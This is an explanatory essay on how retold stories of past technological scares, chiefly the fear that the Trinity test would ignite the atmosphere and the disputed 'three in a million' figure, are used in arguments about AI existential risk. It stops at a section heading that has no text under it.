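# How retold stories of past technological scares shape arguments about AI risk

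## Which past scares are retold in debates about AI, and to argue what?

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often appeal to earlier fears about technology, such as the fears that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, that a particle collider might make a black hole, that gene splicing might create new plagues, and that the Y2K date bug might bring down the world's computers. None of these disasters happened, and those who warn about AI and those who doubt the warnings draw conflicting lessons from this. Both usually rely on a retold scare, which is the popular version of a past fear about a technology, as someone uses it in a later argument. The version that survives tends to be the one that serves the purposes of the people retelling it.

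The current debate is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. An epidemic that killed a million people and then ended would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would recover. The worry about AI is that developers will lose control of a system that is far more capable than people and has different goals. At the end of 2023, *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gathered estimates of the risk ranging from about 1% to near certainty. The median researcher in one survey gave 5–10%. Estimates still varied widely in 2026, when Garton Ash's *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* reported Elon Musk's figure of 10–20% and the view of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, that "we're toast".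 A few weeks later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI already does harm and carries real risks, but that the end-of-the-world scenarios are fantasies.

Extinction by AI has never happened, so there is no record from which to estimate its likelihood, as insurers can for house fires. AI researchers also have no agreed way of calculating the risk from theory, as AI Impacts points out, whereas the physicists who built the atomic bomb understood the relevant physics well enough to try. Both sides therefore rely on forecasts, and it is these they disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises, then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. The conclusions were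 incompatible in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The speakers disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but seldom about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun reasoned that countermeasures have followed breakthroughs throughout history, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reasoned that extinction allows no second attempt.

LeCun's premise uses the past to predict the future, and some people reject that kind of argument outright. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) wrote in *AI Risk Skepticism* that history is a shaky basis for dismissing the risk of AI. They were criticizing doubters, but if AI really is too new for history to guide anyone, the same objection applies to people who cite the atomic bomb to warn about AI.

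### The stories as people usually tell them

In one retold story, the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, feared in 1945 that the first explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. They put the chance at about three in a million, decided they could accept it, and set off the bomb. This is the Compton figure, which people attribute to the physicist Arthur Compton. Many versions add that the physicist Enrico Fermi offered colleagues a bet on whether the fire would consume only New Mexico or the whole world. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* opens with that bet.

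In the collider story, the press reported in 1999 that a new machine for smashing atomic nuclei together might make a miniature black hole and destroy the planet. Physicists told everyone not to worry and switched it on, and no disaster followed.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA) and feared that an altered microbe would escape from a laboratory and start a plague. They agreed to a moratorium, a temporary halt to their own experiments. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and wrote safety rules. They then went back to work, and no plague followed.

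Y2K, short for "year 2000", was a computer problem that arose because programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) gives the example of a computer calculating the age of someone born in 1950. In 1999 it subtracts 50 from 99 and gets 49, but in 2000 it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets −50. As the story goes, experts predicted that computers everywhere would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999, the world panicked and spent a fortune, and then little went wrong.

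### What people argue from them

Doubters mostly retell past scares to argue that warnings usually prove false. James Lewis, a technology analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that AI is the latest in a series of panics, and that all of them were wrong. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), Kitson goes back to the 1940s, when newspapers warned that the first electronic computers might reduce humanity to "degenerate serfs". On this view, people should start out skeptical of any new warning, before they look at its details.

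People who warn about AI tend to prefer the story of the atomic bomb, because they take it as proof that experts have gambled with the world before. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement urging the American government to support an international means of slowing AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), akrolsmir's public copy of the signatures and remarks, includes a comment from Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI. Zhao wrote that Manhattan Project scientists thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran their test anyway, and that a race with China could push people into "terribly excessive safety risks" again. The story is persuasive here because the people who took the risk were some of the best physicists of the century, under pressure from a war.

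The recombinant DNA story supports a more hopeful claim, that scientists can govern themselves. AI Impacts compares it with the moratorium on the most advanced AI systems proposed in a 2023 open letter. The biologists kept to their moratorium even though many of them disagreed about the danger, whereas the AI developers carried on. Today's developers disagree about whether they could do better by themselves. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories of the July statement held that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone, so they turned to Washington. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, still wanted the laboratories to start designing a mechanism voluntarily, before the government stepped in.

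Writers use Y2K to make a fourth argument, that people mistake successful prevention for a false alarm. This is called the preparedness paradox. For example, after a flood wall has kept a town dry for twenty years, residents begin to ask why they paid for it. Selfridge, in *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past*, describes Y2K as a real technical risk that came to look like mass overreaction. Loeb complains of an "unfortunate habit" of looking back at it with a shrug or a laugh, when it was a challenge that people met. Loeb worries that AI is spreading into banking, telecommunications and energy for efficiency, as two-digit dates once did, until everyone depends on it. Loeb does not use Y2K to predict an AI apocalypse, and this concern is less dramatic but perhaps nearer.

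Writers who fear AI and writers who distrust that fear both retell these stories. In late 2023 the columnist Peggy Noonan, who fears AI, described Y2K as the disaster that never came. In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, Noonan allowed that remedies "may have saved the day", but ended by asking readers to treat AI as Y2K, "only real", which makes sense only if Y2K was not real. In *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* (2026), Willies grants that the bug was real but calls the response a spending frenzy and accuses corporations of making money from the same kind of fear today. A writer can therefore believe that Y2K was a real problem and that the alarm about it did harm, without fully agreeing with either camp.

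### What "nothing happened" can hide

All four stories end without the feared disaster, and much of the argument is about what that means. If a tenant smells gas in the kitchen one evening and warns the neighbours, and the building is still standing in the morning, at least four different things could have happened overnight.

| Outcome | What went on in the kitchen | Was there a real danger? |
|---|---|---|
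| False alarm | The smell came from a blocked drain, as the tenant learned the next day | No, but nobody knew that during the night |
| Averted disaster | An engineer found a leaking pipe and shut the valve | Yes, and somebody removed it |
| Danger ruled out by calculation | An engineer measured the leak and worked out that, in a room with that much air, the gas could never become thick enough to burn | No, and the engineer knew it before the tenant went to bed |
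| Danger that luck spared us | Gas filled the room all night and nobody lit a match | Yes, and nobody removed it |

A false alarm is a warning about a disaster that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. An averted disaster is one that would have happened if people had not acted on the warning. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards because no disaster happens in either case, and fixing a real problem can remove the evidence that it existed.

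A danger that someone rules out by calculation is like a false alarm in that it would never have struck anyway. But the people involved went ahead knowing that, or at least with good reason to think so. It would be odd to hold the episode against whoever first asked the question, or to call the people who went ahead gamblers if they had a sound calculation at the time.

Calculations of this kind often yield an upper bound, a figure the probability is shown not to exceed, rather than a best estimate. For example, a bus company might have made its last 1,000 trips without a breakdown. If the chance of a breakdown were 3 in 1,000 on each trip, a run that long would happen only about one time in twenty, so the company can be fairly confident that the chance is lower than 3 in 1,000. But the true figure might be one in a million. Quoting the bound as an estimate therefore makes the buses sound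 far more dangerous than anyone has reason to believe.

Luck is the hardest of the four to recognise, especially when warnings are given as percentages, as warnings about AI often are. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, it will probably not happen, but a warning that gave those odds was still correct. The political scientist John Mueller complains in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) that if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists will be able to claim they were 90 percent right. His complaint is fair in that one decade without disaster can hardly refute such a forecast, but such a decade would not confirm the doubters' view either.

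Extinction adds a further difficulty, known as observer selection. Nobody survives to record an extinction, so anyone who counts humanity's past extinctions will count zero, whether the risks were tiny or large. This bias is strongest for disasters that would leave no survivors, such as the atmosphere catching fire. It hardly affects Y2K, because plenty of people would have lived through widespread computer failures and written about them.

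### One similar case, or a tally of many

Writers on AI often shift between two ways of forecasting from the past. The first is argument by analogy, which relies on one similar case. A patient facing an operation might expect to do well because a neighbour of the same age had it last year and did well. This argument is only as strong as the similarity between the two cases. The second way uses a reference class, the set of past cases with which one compares a new case, to find a base rate, the share of those cases that turned out a given way. If six of the hospital's last 200 patients died, those 200 are the reference class and the base rate of death is 3%. The weak point of this method is the choice of class. If most of the 200 were fifty and fit, 3% probably understates the risk for a patient of ninety with a bad heart.

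In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita calls the making of the atomic bomb perhaps the only precedent that sheds light on people who build an AI they think could destroy civilisation. After examining why the physicists kept going, Tallarita concludes that superintelligent AI, if it is possible, will very probably be built for some of the same reasons. An opponent of this argument has to say where the two cases differ. Replying that most scares come to nothing doesn't answer it, because the claim is about the builders' motives and would stand even if the bomb had never threatened anyone. Many people do dispute the likeness. Gibbons, in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

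Mueller and Lewis, in the CSIS essay, argue from tallies of past warnings, so their arguments depend on which warnings they include and how they judge each one. Lewis lists famine, overpopulation, peak oil and even the zombie apocalypse. He also includes a pundit who warned in 2019 that a new pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. Covid-19 followed almost at once, but Lewis counts the prediction as wrong because the disease killed 7 million people over three years. A more lenient judge might have given the pundit some credit for predicting a pandemic.

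The lesson drawn from nuclear war depends on whether it is classified as a panic or an averted disaster. Lewis leaves it off the list of panics, considering it the one technological danger that really did threaten humanity's existence. Mueller includes it, citing the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's declaration in 1979 that nothing could prevent a third world war. Yet Mueller also endorses the view that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint is what prevented nuclear war, then Morgenthau was wrong to think the war inevitable, but the danger was real, and the case belongs among the averted disasters.

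## How did physicists rule out igniting the atmosphere?

Physicists ruled out igniting the atmosphere by comparing how fast very hot air could gain energy from nuclear reactions with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, a nuclear fire in the air must go out, however hot the bomb. The fullest surviving version of this calculation is LA-602, a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The report explains why the air did not burn, but it was finished in August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, so it can't establish how much the physicists knew before the test.

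### From Berkeley to the first test

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium and plutonium. The fear was about fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, as they do in the Sun. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which in a gas requires enormous heat. Chadwick and Reed (2024), in *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion*, trace American work on a fusion bomb to the autumn of 1941, when Fermi suggested to Teller that a fission bomb might supply that heat.

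In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to discuss how to build a fission bomb. Teller, Konopinski and Hans Bethe were there, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) recounts that after only two days the group considered the fission bomb a "settled issue", and Teller used the spare time to promote a fusion weapon, the "Super". The worry about the atmosphere arose at the same meeting. If a fission bomb could ignite fusion fuel, it might also ignite the air. The fear was that nitrogen nuclei near the explosion would fuse, heating the surrounding air until more nitrogen fused, and that the reaction would spread around the world.

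Bethe, who had worked out before the war how stars produce their energy, soon found faults in the argument. Wiescher writes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* that Bethe dismissed the idea out of hand. Oppenheimer took it seriously enough to travel by train to consult Arthur Compton, a leading expert on radiation who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), they discussed it at a holiday home on a lake in Michigan. Compton later recalled that they wanted more experiments before they could be sure. The Compton figure of three in a million comes from another late account of the episode.

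The project ran experiments on the fusion reactions it hoped to use. In a letter of 25 July 1942, Oppenheimer asked for a measurement of how readily deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, fuse with each other. Chadwick and Reed report that physicists at Purdue University made this measurement the following year. But nobody measured how readily nitrogen fuses with nitrogen before the first test. That required an accelerator that could fire nitrogen nuclei at a nitrogen target, and the Americans didn't build one for the purpose until the 1950s.

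The test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026) gives the bomb a core of about 6 kg of plutonium and a yield equal to about 21,000 tons of TNT. Fermi's offer to bet colleagues beforehand on the end of the world was a joke, since anyone who bet on it could never have collected. By then physicists knew that the atmosphere could not catch fire, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

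James Conant, a chemist, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators, was watching. He expected a quick flash. When the light lasted for seconds, his first thought was that "something had gone wrong" and that the atmosphere had ignited, which people nearby had joked about a few minutes earlier. Conant had not done the calculations, so his fright does little to show whether the theorists had settled the question, but it is good evidence that the idea had spread well beyond them.

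### The energy balance

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller first looked for the most dangerous reaction in air. Oxygen and the rarer gases have more stable nuclei than nitrogen and would yield comparatively little energy. Hydrogen was a possible exception, because a bomb over the sea could throw up clouds of steam, but they found that it could not add much. That left collisions between two nuclei of nitrogen-14, the ordinary kind of nitrogen, which can produce a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). These fly apart with a combined energy of 17.7 million electronvolts. For comparison, burning one molecule of natural gas releases about 9 electronvolts.

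The three authors next estimated how often nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it, so the authors assumed that nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, which gave 2 barns, or 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. In one version of the calculation they ignored the electrical repulsion between the nuclei and used 2 barns at every speed. In the other they reduced the figure for slower collisions, using George Gamow's theory of how rarely slow nuclei get through the repulsion. They also assumed that every fusion would release the full 17.7 MeV, although many would release less. Their stated policy was "exaggerating the dangers" wherever their knowledge was uncertain.

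The energy that fusion supplies, for each nitrogen nucleus in the air, is then

energy gained per second = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and ⟨σv⟩ is the cross section multiplied by the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, averaged over all the speeds in the hot gas. The formula includes a factor of one half because each fusion uses up two nuclei. Physicists often give very high temperatures in MeV too, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees. With a constant cross section of 2 barns, the formula gives about 420,000 MeV per second at a temperature of 1 MeV. The gain grows with the square root of the temperature, reaching about 1.3 million MeV per second at 10 MeV.

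The hot region also loses energy. At these temperatures the electrons have come loose from their atoms. The fragments from each fusion share their energy mostly with other nuclei, which have similar masses, and the nuclei pass it on more slowly to the much lighter electrons. When an electron flies past a nucleus, the nucleus pulls it off course and the electron gives off x-rays, known as bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Air lets these x-rays through, so they carry energy out of the hot region. To find out how much, the physicists calculated the temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as they received it from the nuclei.

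Wiescher and Langanke note, however, that the Trinity fireball was opaque 16 milliseconds after the explosion and held its heat in. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had considered a region large enough to trap its own radiation, but this did not help the fire. At the temperatures fusion needed, the trapped radiation would have to contain many orders of magnitude more energy than the reactions could produce.

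They divided the loss by the gain and called the result the safety factor. It falls as the temperature rises, reaching its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV. At that point each nucleus would gain about 1.3 million MeV per second and lose about 2.1 million. Hot air with a safety factor above 1 cools down, and because the factor is higher at lower temperatures, the ratio of loss to gain increases as the air cools. The air could heat itself further and ignite the air around it only if the factor were below 1.

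The figure of 1.6 is a ratio of two rates of energy flow, so its closeness to 1 does not indicate how likely the world was to burn. It is also deliberately low, because the physicists overstated the energy gain at each doubtful step, and the true factor should be larger. Their calculation therefore gave an upper bound on how fast the air could heat itself, and even that rate was too low to keep a fire going.

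### Heating enough air

The safety factor describes air that is already at 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. A bomb would first have to heat a large amount of air to that temperature at once. In a small hot region, the fragments from each fusion would escape into cold air before they had shared their energy. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated that the region would need a radius of about 57 metres to keep a substantial part of that energy.

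A sphere of air that size contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. To heat them all to 10 MeV, a fission bomb would have to split about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all its energy went into the air. Trinity's yield corresponds to splitting a little over one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of more than a million. The physicists also estimated that at most about 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in this way, which raises the shortfall to a factor of more than a hundred million.

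They thought a fusion bomb might be more dangerous, because less of its energy would turn into radiation inside the bomb. Even so, they estimated that it would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a hot region that large, electrons would also lose a significant amount of energy to escaping X-rays that collided with them, a process called inverse Compton scattering. They concluded in their summary that this extra loss would make a chain reaction in air "impossible" even with a bomb of that size.

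Wiescher and Langanke read the summary differently, inferring that more powerful weapons remained a potential danger. Their quotation ends with the statement that only bombs much larger than those planned could reach such temperatures. But the next sentence in the summary, about the extra drain, deals with those larger bombs.

### The reservations on the last page

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less sure at the end of the report than in the summary. On the last page of text, they conceded that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going in the atmosphere. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through ground shock and radioactive contamination. In the final sentence, they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

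These reservations are not equally serious. The warning about contamination applies only if someone builds a bomb large enough to set hundreds of metres of air reacting. The lack of experiments was a real gap, although the physicists had tried to cover it by assuming the worst about the number that mattered most. The possibility of another mode of burning is the hardest to dismiss, because a calculation about known processes cannot exclude an unknown one. It is a reason to look for evidence that does not depend on having thought of every process.

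### What physicists had worked out before the test

LA-602 dates from 1946, after the Trinity test, though people sometimes assume it came first. Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) places it six months before the test, which would make it a safety study that the physicists had when they went ahead. They relied on earlier work, and much less of that work is available. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on the subject in 1943. The historian Alex Wellerstein found a reference to it but had not been able to see it, and did not know whether its reasoning was the same as LA-602's.

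The best evidence about the earlier work is in the laboratory's official history, written in 1946 and 1947. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) reports that physicists gave the question "the most careful attention" early in the project. They picked out the reaction between nitrogen nuclei, assumed the largest cross sections that theory allowed, and found that energy losses exceeded gains at any temperature. At 3 MeV, more than a hundred times hotter than a fission bomb, they calculated that the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. The method closely resembles that of LA-602, which suggests that the 1946 report grew out of the earlier work. However, this part of the history was written after the test, when the outcome was known.

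Bethe remembered it in much the same way. In a 1991 interview quoted by a Physics Forums user called undefined314, he said that Teller had put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos and that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Bethe mentioned "one or two very good papers". One of them may be the missing 1943 report, but Bethe did not date them and was looking back more than forty years.

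Even without the missing report, we can ask what a good physicist could have shown from the knowledge of the time. Bethe (1946) did this in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, eight months after Trinity. A bomb contains many times more inert material than active material, including the firing mechanism and the reflector around the core. This inert material absorbs heat, so the surrounding air reaches only about a million degrees. Bethe compared this with the centre of an ordinary star, at about 20 million degrees. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, yet even their fastest important reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. These reactions can keep going because a star is so large that its heat escapes very slowly, whereas a small hot patch on Earth would lose its heat almost at once. Even at the temperature of a star, the most likely reactions would produce heat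 at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace that loss.

That figure differs from 1.6 because the two assume different temperatures. Fusion is much more likely in hotter gas, so the margin is far smaller under the worst conditions the theorists could imagine than under those a bomb could create.

| Temperature | Where it applies | Energy lost for each unit gained |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million degrees | Air or water around a bomb of the 1945 type | Much more than 10²⁶ |
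| About 20 million degrees | The centre of an ordinary star | At least 10²⁶ |
| About 35 billion degrees (3 MeV) | The case in the official history | 60 |
| Just over 116 billion degrees (10 MeV) | The worst case in LA-602 | About 1.6 |

The first two rows are Bethe's and cover the most likely reactions in air and water, while the last two cover only nitrogen. The comparison is therefore rough, but a difference of a few powers of ten would not change the conclusion. Bethe concluded that the bombs were "safe by enormous margins". He treated the stars only as supporting evidence, because astronomers had worked out their internal temperatures from theory.

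### Bridgman's objection and the later checks

Percy Bridgman, who won the 1946 Nobel Prize in physics for work on high pressures, did not find this kind of reasoning good enough. In the spring of that year, the American navy was preparing to explode atomic bombs among a fleet of ships in the Pacific, with one of the explosions under water. Bridgman wrote to Bethe that such a bomb might start fusion in the sea. He admitted to knowing little nuclear physics, but he thought that the best human mind could not foresee everything that might happen in new territory, and that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked very weak.

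Bridgman's main fear was that the public would one day learn that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence, and would turn against science altogether. He did not really expect the sea to burn. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything significant. Bethe's calculations could show a physicist that the margin was huge, but they gave outsiders little reason to trust the physicists, so most people had to take the answer on authority. Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the tests, assured the public that the bomb would not turn the sea to gas and drop all the world's ships to the bottom. LA-602 remained secret until 1979, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

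The missing experiment came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and other nuclei fuse. For security reasons, no one directly told Alexander Zucker and the other young physicists who made the measurements what they were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion turned out to be less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. In his own paper, Wiescher says that the measurements confirmed Teller's estimates. The two statements are compatible if the estimate is treated as an upper limit, as Wiescher does, because a measured value below the limit would confirm it.

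These measurements are better evidence than the fact that the world survived Trinity and the hundreds of tests that followed. Observer selection distorts that record, because no one would have survived to record a test that ignited the atmosphere. Zucker's experiment avoided this problem because its instruments would have shown if nitrogen fused more easily than the theorists assumed, and no one would have died as a result.

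The difficulty of building a fusion bomb was further evidence that the atmosphere would not ignite. Deuterium is far easier to fuse than nitrogen, yet getting it to burn took years of deliberate effort. In an October 1944 letter that Chadwick and Reed quote, Conant wrote that he thought a real super bomb was at least as distant as the fission bomb had been when he first heard of it. If a fission bomb could hardly ignite the best available fuel, it was most unlikely to ignite ordinary air.

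Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore laboratory in California, published the most thorough analysis in 1979, after an article in 1975 had revived the fear and Bethe had rebutted it. They calculated what it would take for a nuclear explosion to spread without limit through an atmosphere or an ocean. They found that nitrogen could never sustain such an explosion. The oceans could, but only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium as they do and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons. That is 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, a 50-megaton device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. They concluded that igniting the real atmosphere or oceans was impossible under any circumstances.

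### How strong was the case in July 1945?

The physicists who went ahead with Trinity did not have the Oak Ridge measurements or the work of Weaver and Wood. They had some experimental evidence for how fast a fireball would lose energy, but only theory for how fast it would gain energy. Wiescher describes secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame, on how electrons and radiation interact with matter, that confirmed Compton's estimates of the rate of energy loss.

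At the temperatures a bomb could produce, the safety margin was large enough to absorb even a hundredfold error in the predicted fusion rate. Errors that large were possible. During the war, physicists found that deuterium fuses with tritium about a hundred times more readily than with itself, and Chadwick and Reed say that in 1942 there was no theoretical basis for predicting such a large value. A hundredfold error would exceed the safety factor of 60 in the official history, but that factor applied only to air far hotter than Trinity could make it, and the physicists had already assumed the largest cross section that theory allowed. Bethe even allowed for a resonance (an energy at which a reaction becomes much more likely) of the greatest possible strength, and the result was still many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

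Teller gave a more cautious verdict three months after the test. He wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a fusion bomb igniting the atmosphere, but that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was campaigning for the fusion bomb and had a motive to make it look safe by comparison. But he had also been the first to raise the alarm, and his view is probably fair. In 1945 a physicist could still reasonably have worried about a process that nobody had thought of. Later work has shown that such a process is very unlikely.

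Of the four explanations for a disaster that never happened, the one that best fits Trinity is therefore that physicists ruled out the danger by calculation. Calling it luck would require showing that they had no good grounds for confidence, and Bethe's article makes that difficult because it relies mainly on prewar theory. If the 1943 report's margins were much thinner than those in the official history, or its argument much weaker, the physicists would still have been right to go ahead, but less careful than they later claimed.

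## Where did the "three in a million" chance come from?

The earliest known source for the "three in a million" figure is a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, fourteen years after the Trinity test. Buck wrote that this was the largest risk Arthur Compton would accept, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. The physicists' known calculations compare how fast hot air gains and loses energy, and they don't give a probability of disaster. Later writers have given figures ten times larger or nine times smaller, and in a separate story, Enrico Fermi put the chance at 10%.

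### What Buck wrote

Buck, a winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature, wrote the article for The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement, after a conversation with Compton. It describes Oppenheimer's wartime visit to Compton, when they discussed whether an atomic bomb might set off the hydrogen in the sea or the nitrogen in the air. Buck quotes Compton on their conclusion: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance" of ending mankind.

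The number comes towards the end, in Buck's own words. In the passage that Inside Science reproduces, Buck writes that Compton would not go ahead if the chance of vaporizing the Earth proved to be "more than approximately three in one million". Buck adds that calculation "proved the figures slightly less" and that the project continued. The first statement gives the most risk that someone will accept, which a person can choose before doing any physics. Only the second is about how dangerous the bomb was, and Buck gives no figure for that danger and does not name whoever calculated it.

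The direct quotation also fits badly with the paraphrase, since Compton refuses to run the chance in the quotation but accepts it in the paraphrase if it is small enough. Compton had already told the story in a 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, and the science writer Philip Ball points out in Nautilus that many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word. Ball wonders how much of the interview took place. The quotations therefore record what Compton thought, but they can't show that Buck reported a conversation accurately, because she could have copied them from the book.

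Ball also writes that few people knew of the physicists' fears before Buck's article. That may be true of the wartime discussions, but the general idea was already familiar. In March 1946 Bethe mentioned "much public discussion" of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He also mentioned a published story in which a chain reaction destroys the Earth. Buck's article added a precise number for the risk and a scientist who had agreed to accept it.

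### Dudley's warning and Bethe's reply

In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist at the University of Illinois Medical Center, repeated Buck's number in "The Ultimate Catastrophe", an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He warned that an accidental chain reaction could burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans and melt the planet to its core.

The American government asked the Livermore laboratory to look into it. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), the laboratory director's answer, describes a new computer calculation that assumed fusion rates well above the measured ones and a bomb of 375 megatons. The reactions in the air died out after producing less than 2.5% as much energy as the bomb. Batzel concluded that a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea was "completely impossible", and gave no probability. His references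 list LA-602 as declassified on 2 February 1973, so Wiescher and Langanke's date of 1979 is too late. Buck's readers in 1959 could not have compared her number with LA-602, but Dudley could have.

Bethe replied in the Bulletin in 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He added that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war but saw no need to support it with an untrue reason. Dudley accepted some of the criticism and then raised new possibilities, after which the Bulletin's editor closed the correspondence.

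### One in three million and three in 100,000

The number changed again in 2015, when the science journalist John Horgan published his 1991 interview with Bethe online as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In a note at the end, Horgan wrote that Compton approved the test after calculating the odds to be "slightly less" than one in three million, which is a ninth of Buck's figure. Unlike Buck, Horgan leaves out the limit and says Compton did the calculation. Horgan repeated the smaller number in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), when the film *Oppenheimer* came out.

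Two years later The Guardian (2025) printed almost the same sentence, including the words "slightly less", so the newspaper probably took it from Horgan or from someone who copied him. The article was about Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, and a study from his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), calls the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI the "Compton constant". It says that Compton and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 3 in 100,000.

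That is ten times Buck's figure and ninety times the one in the newspaper article about the same study. Writing −5 instead of −6 in the exponent would explain the difference from Buck. Engels and his co-authors warned readers that the story might not be true by calling it "apocryphal", but they went on to write that Compton's estimate made him support the test, as if this had happened.

### Fermi's 10%

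The largest figure in circulation, ten percent, probably began as a joke. Future and Cosmos (2018), a blog, takes it from *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) by Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner. In one of Ellsberg's sources, Fermi remarks before the test that igniting the atmosphere would be a miracle, and that he puts "the chance of a miracle" at about ten percent. The blog concludes that the scientists gambled with all of humanity.

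An old item in Time magazine suggests another possible origin. It describes an unnamed "distinguished scientist" who, just before the test, offered ten-to-one odds that the bomb would set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Taken literally, those odds mean a chance of more than 90%, but nobody could have collected on the bet if the atmosphere had ignited. Bethe told Horgan that Fermi did not believe ignition was possible and offered his bet to relieve the tension.

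Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, later retold the joke as an estimate, writing that "by one account" Fermi thought the probability was as high as 10%.

Fermi may still have had a serious worry. Salisbury CND (2025), a local branch of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, quotes a passage from *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord writes that Fermi calculated that ignition was unlikely but worried about "undiscovered phenomena" that might appear in such extreme heat. Ord's version is more believable than the 10%, because an unknown process was the one thing the calculations could not rule out.

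The versions imply very different levels of danger. One way to compare them is to multiply each probability by the number of people alive in 1945, about 2.3 billion, to get the expected number of deaths.

| Version | Chance of igniting the atmosphere | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Buck (1959), repeated by Dudley (1975) | Slightly less than 3 in 1 million | Just under 6,900 |
| Bethe (1976) | None | 0 |
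| Horgan and The Guardian | Slightly less than 1 in 3 million | Just under 770 |
| Engels and colleagues | Less than 3 in 100,000 | Less than 69,000 |
| CSET, on Fermi | As high as 10% | Up to 230 million |

Expected deaths are an average over many imagined repetitions of the test, which in reality could only have killed nobody or everybody. The totals also leave out everyone who would have been born later. AI Impacts calculates that if future people are counted, a three-in-a-million risk amounts to between 30 million and about 3 × 10⁴⁸ expected deaths, depending on how many people one thinks could live in the future.

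### Did Compton ever hold the figure?

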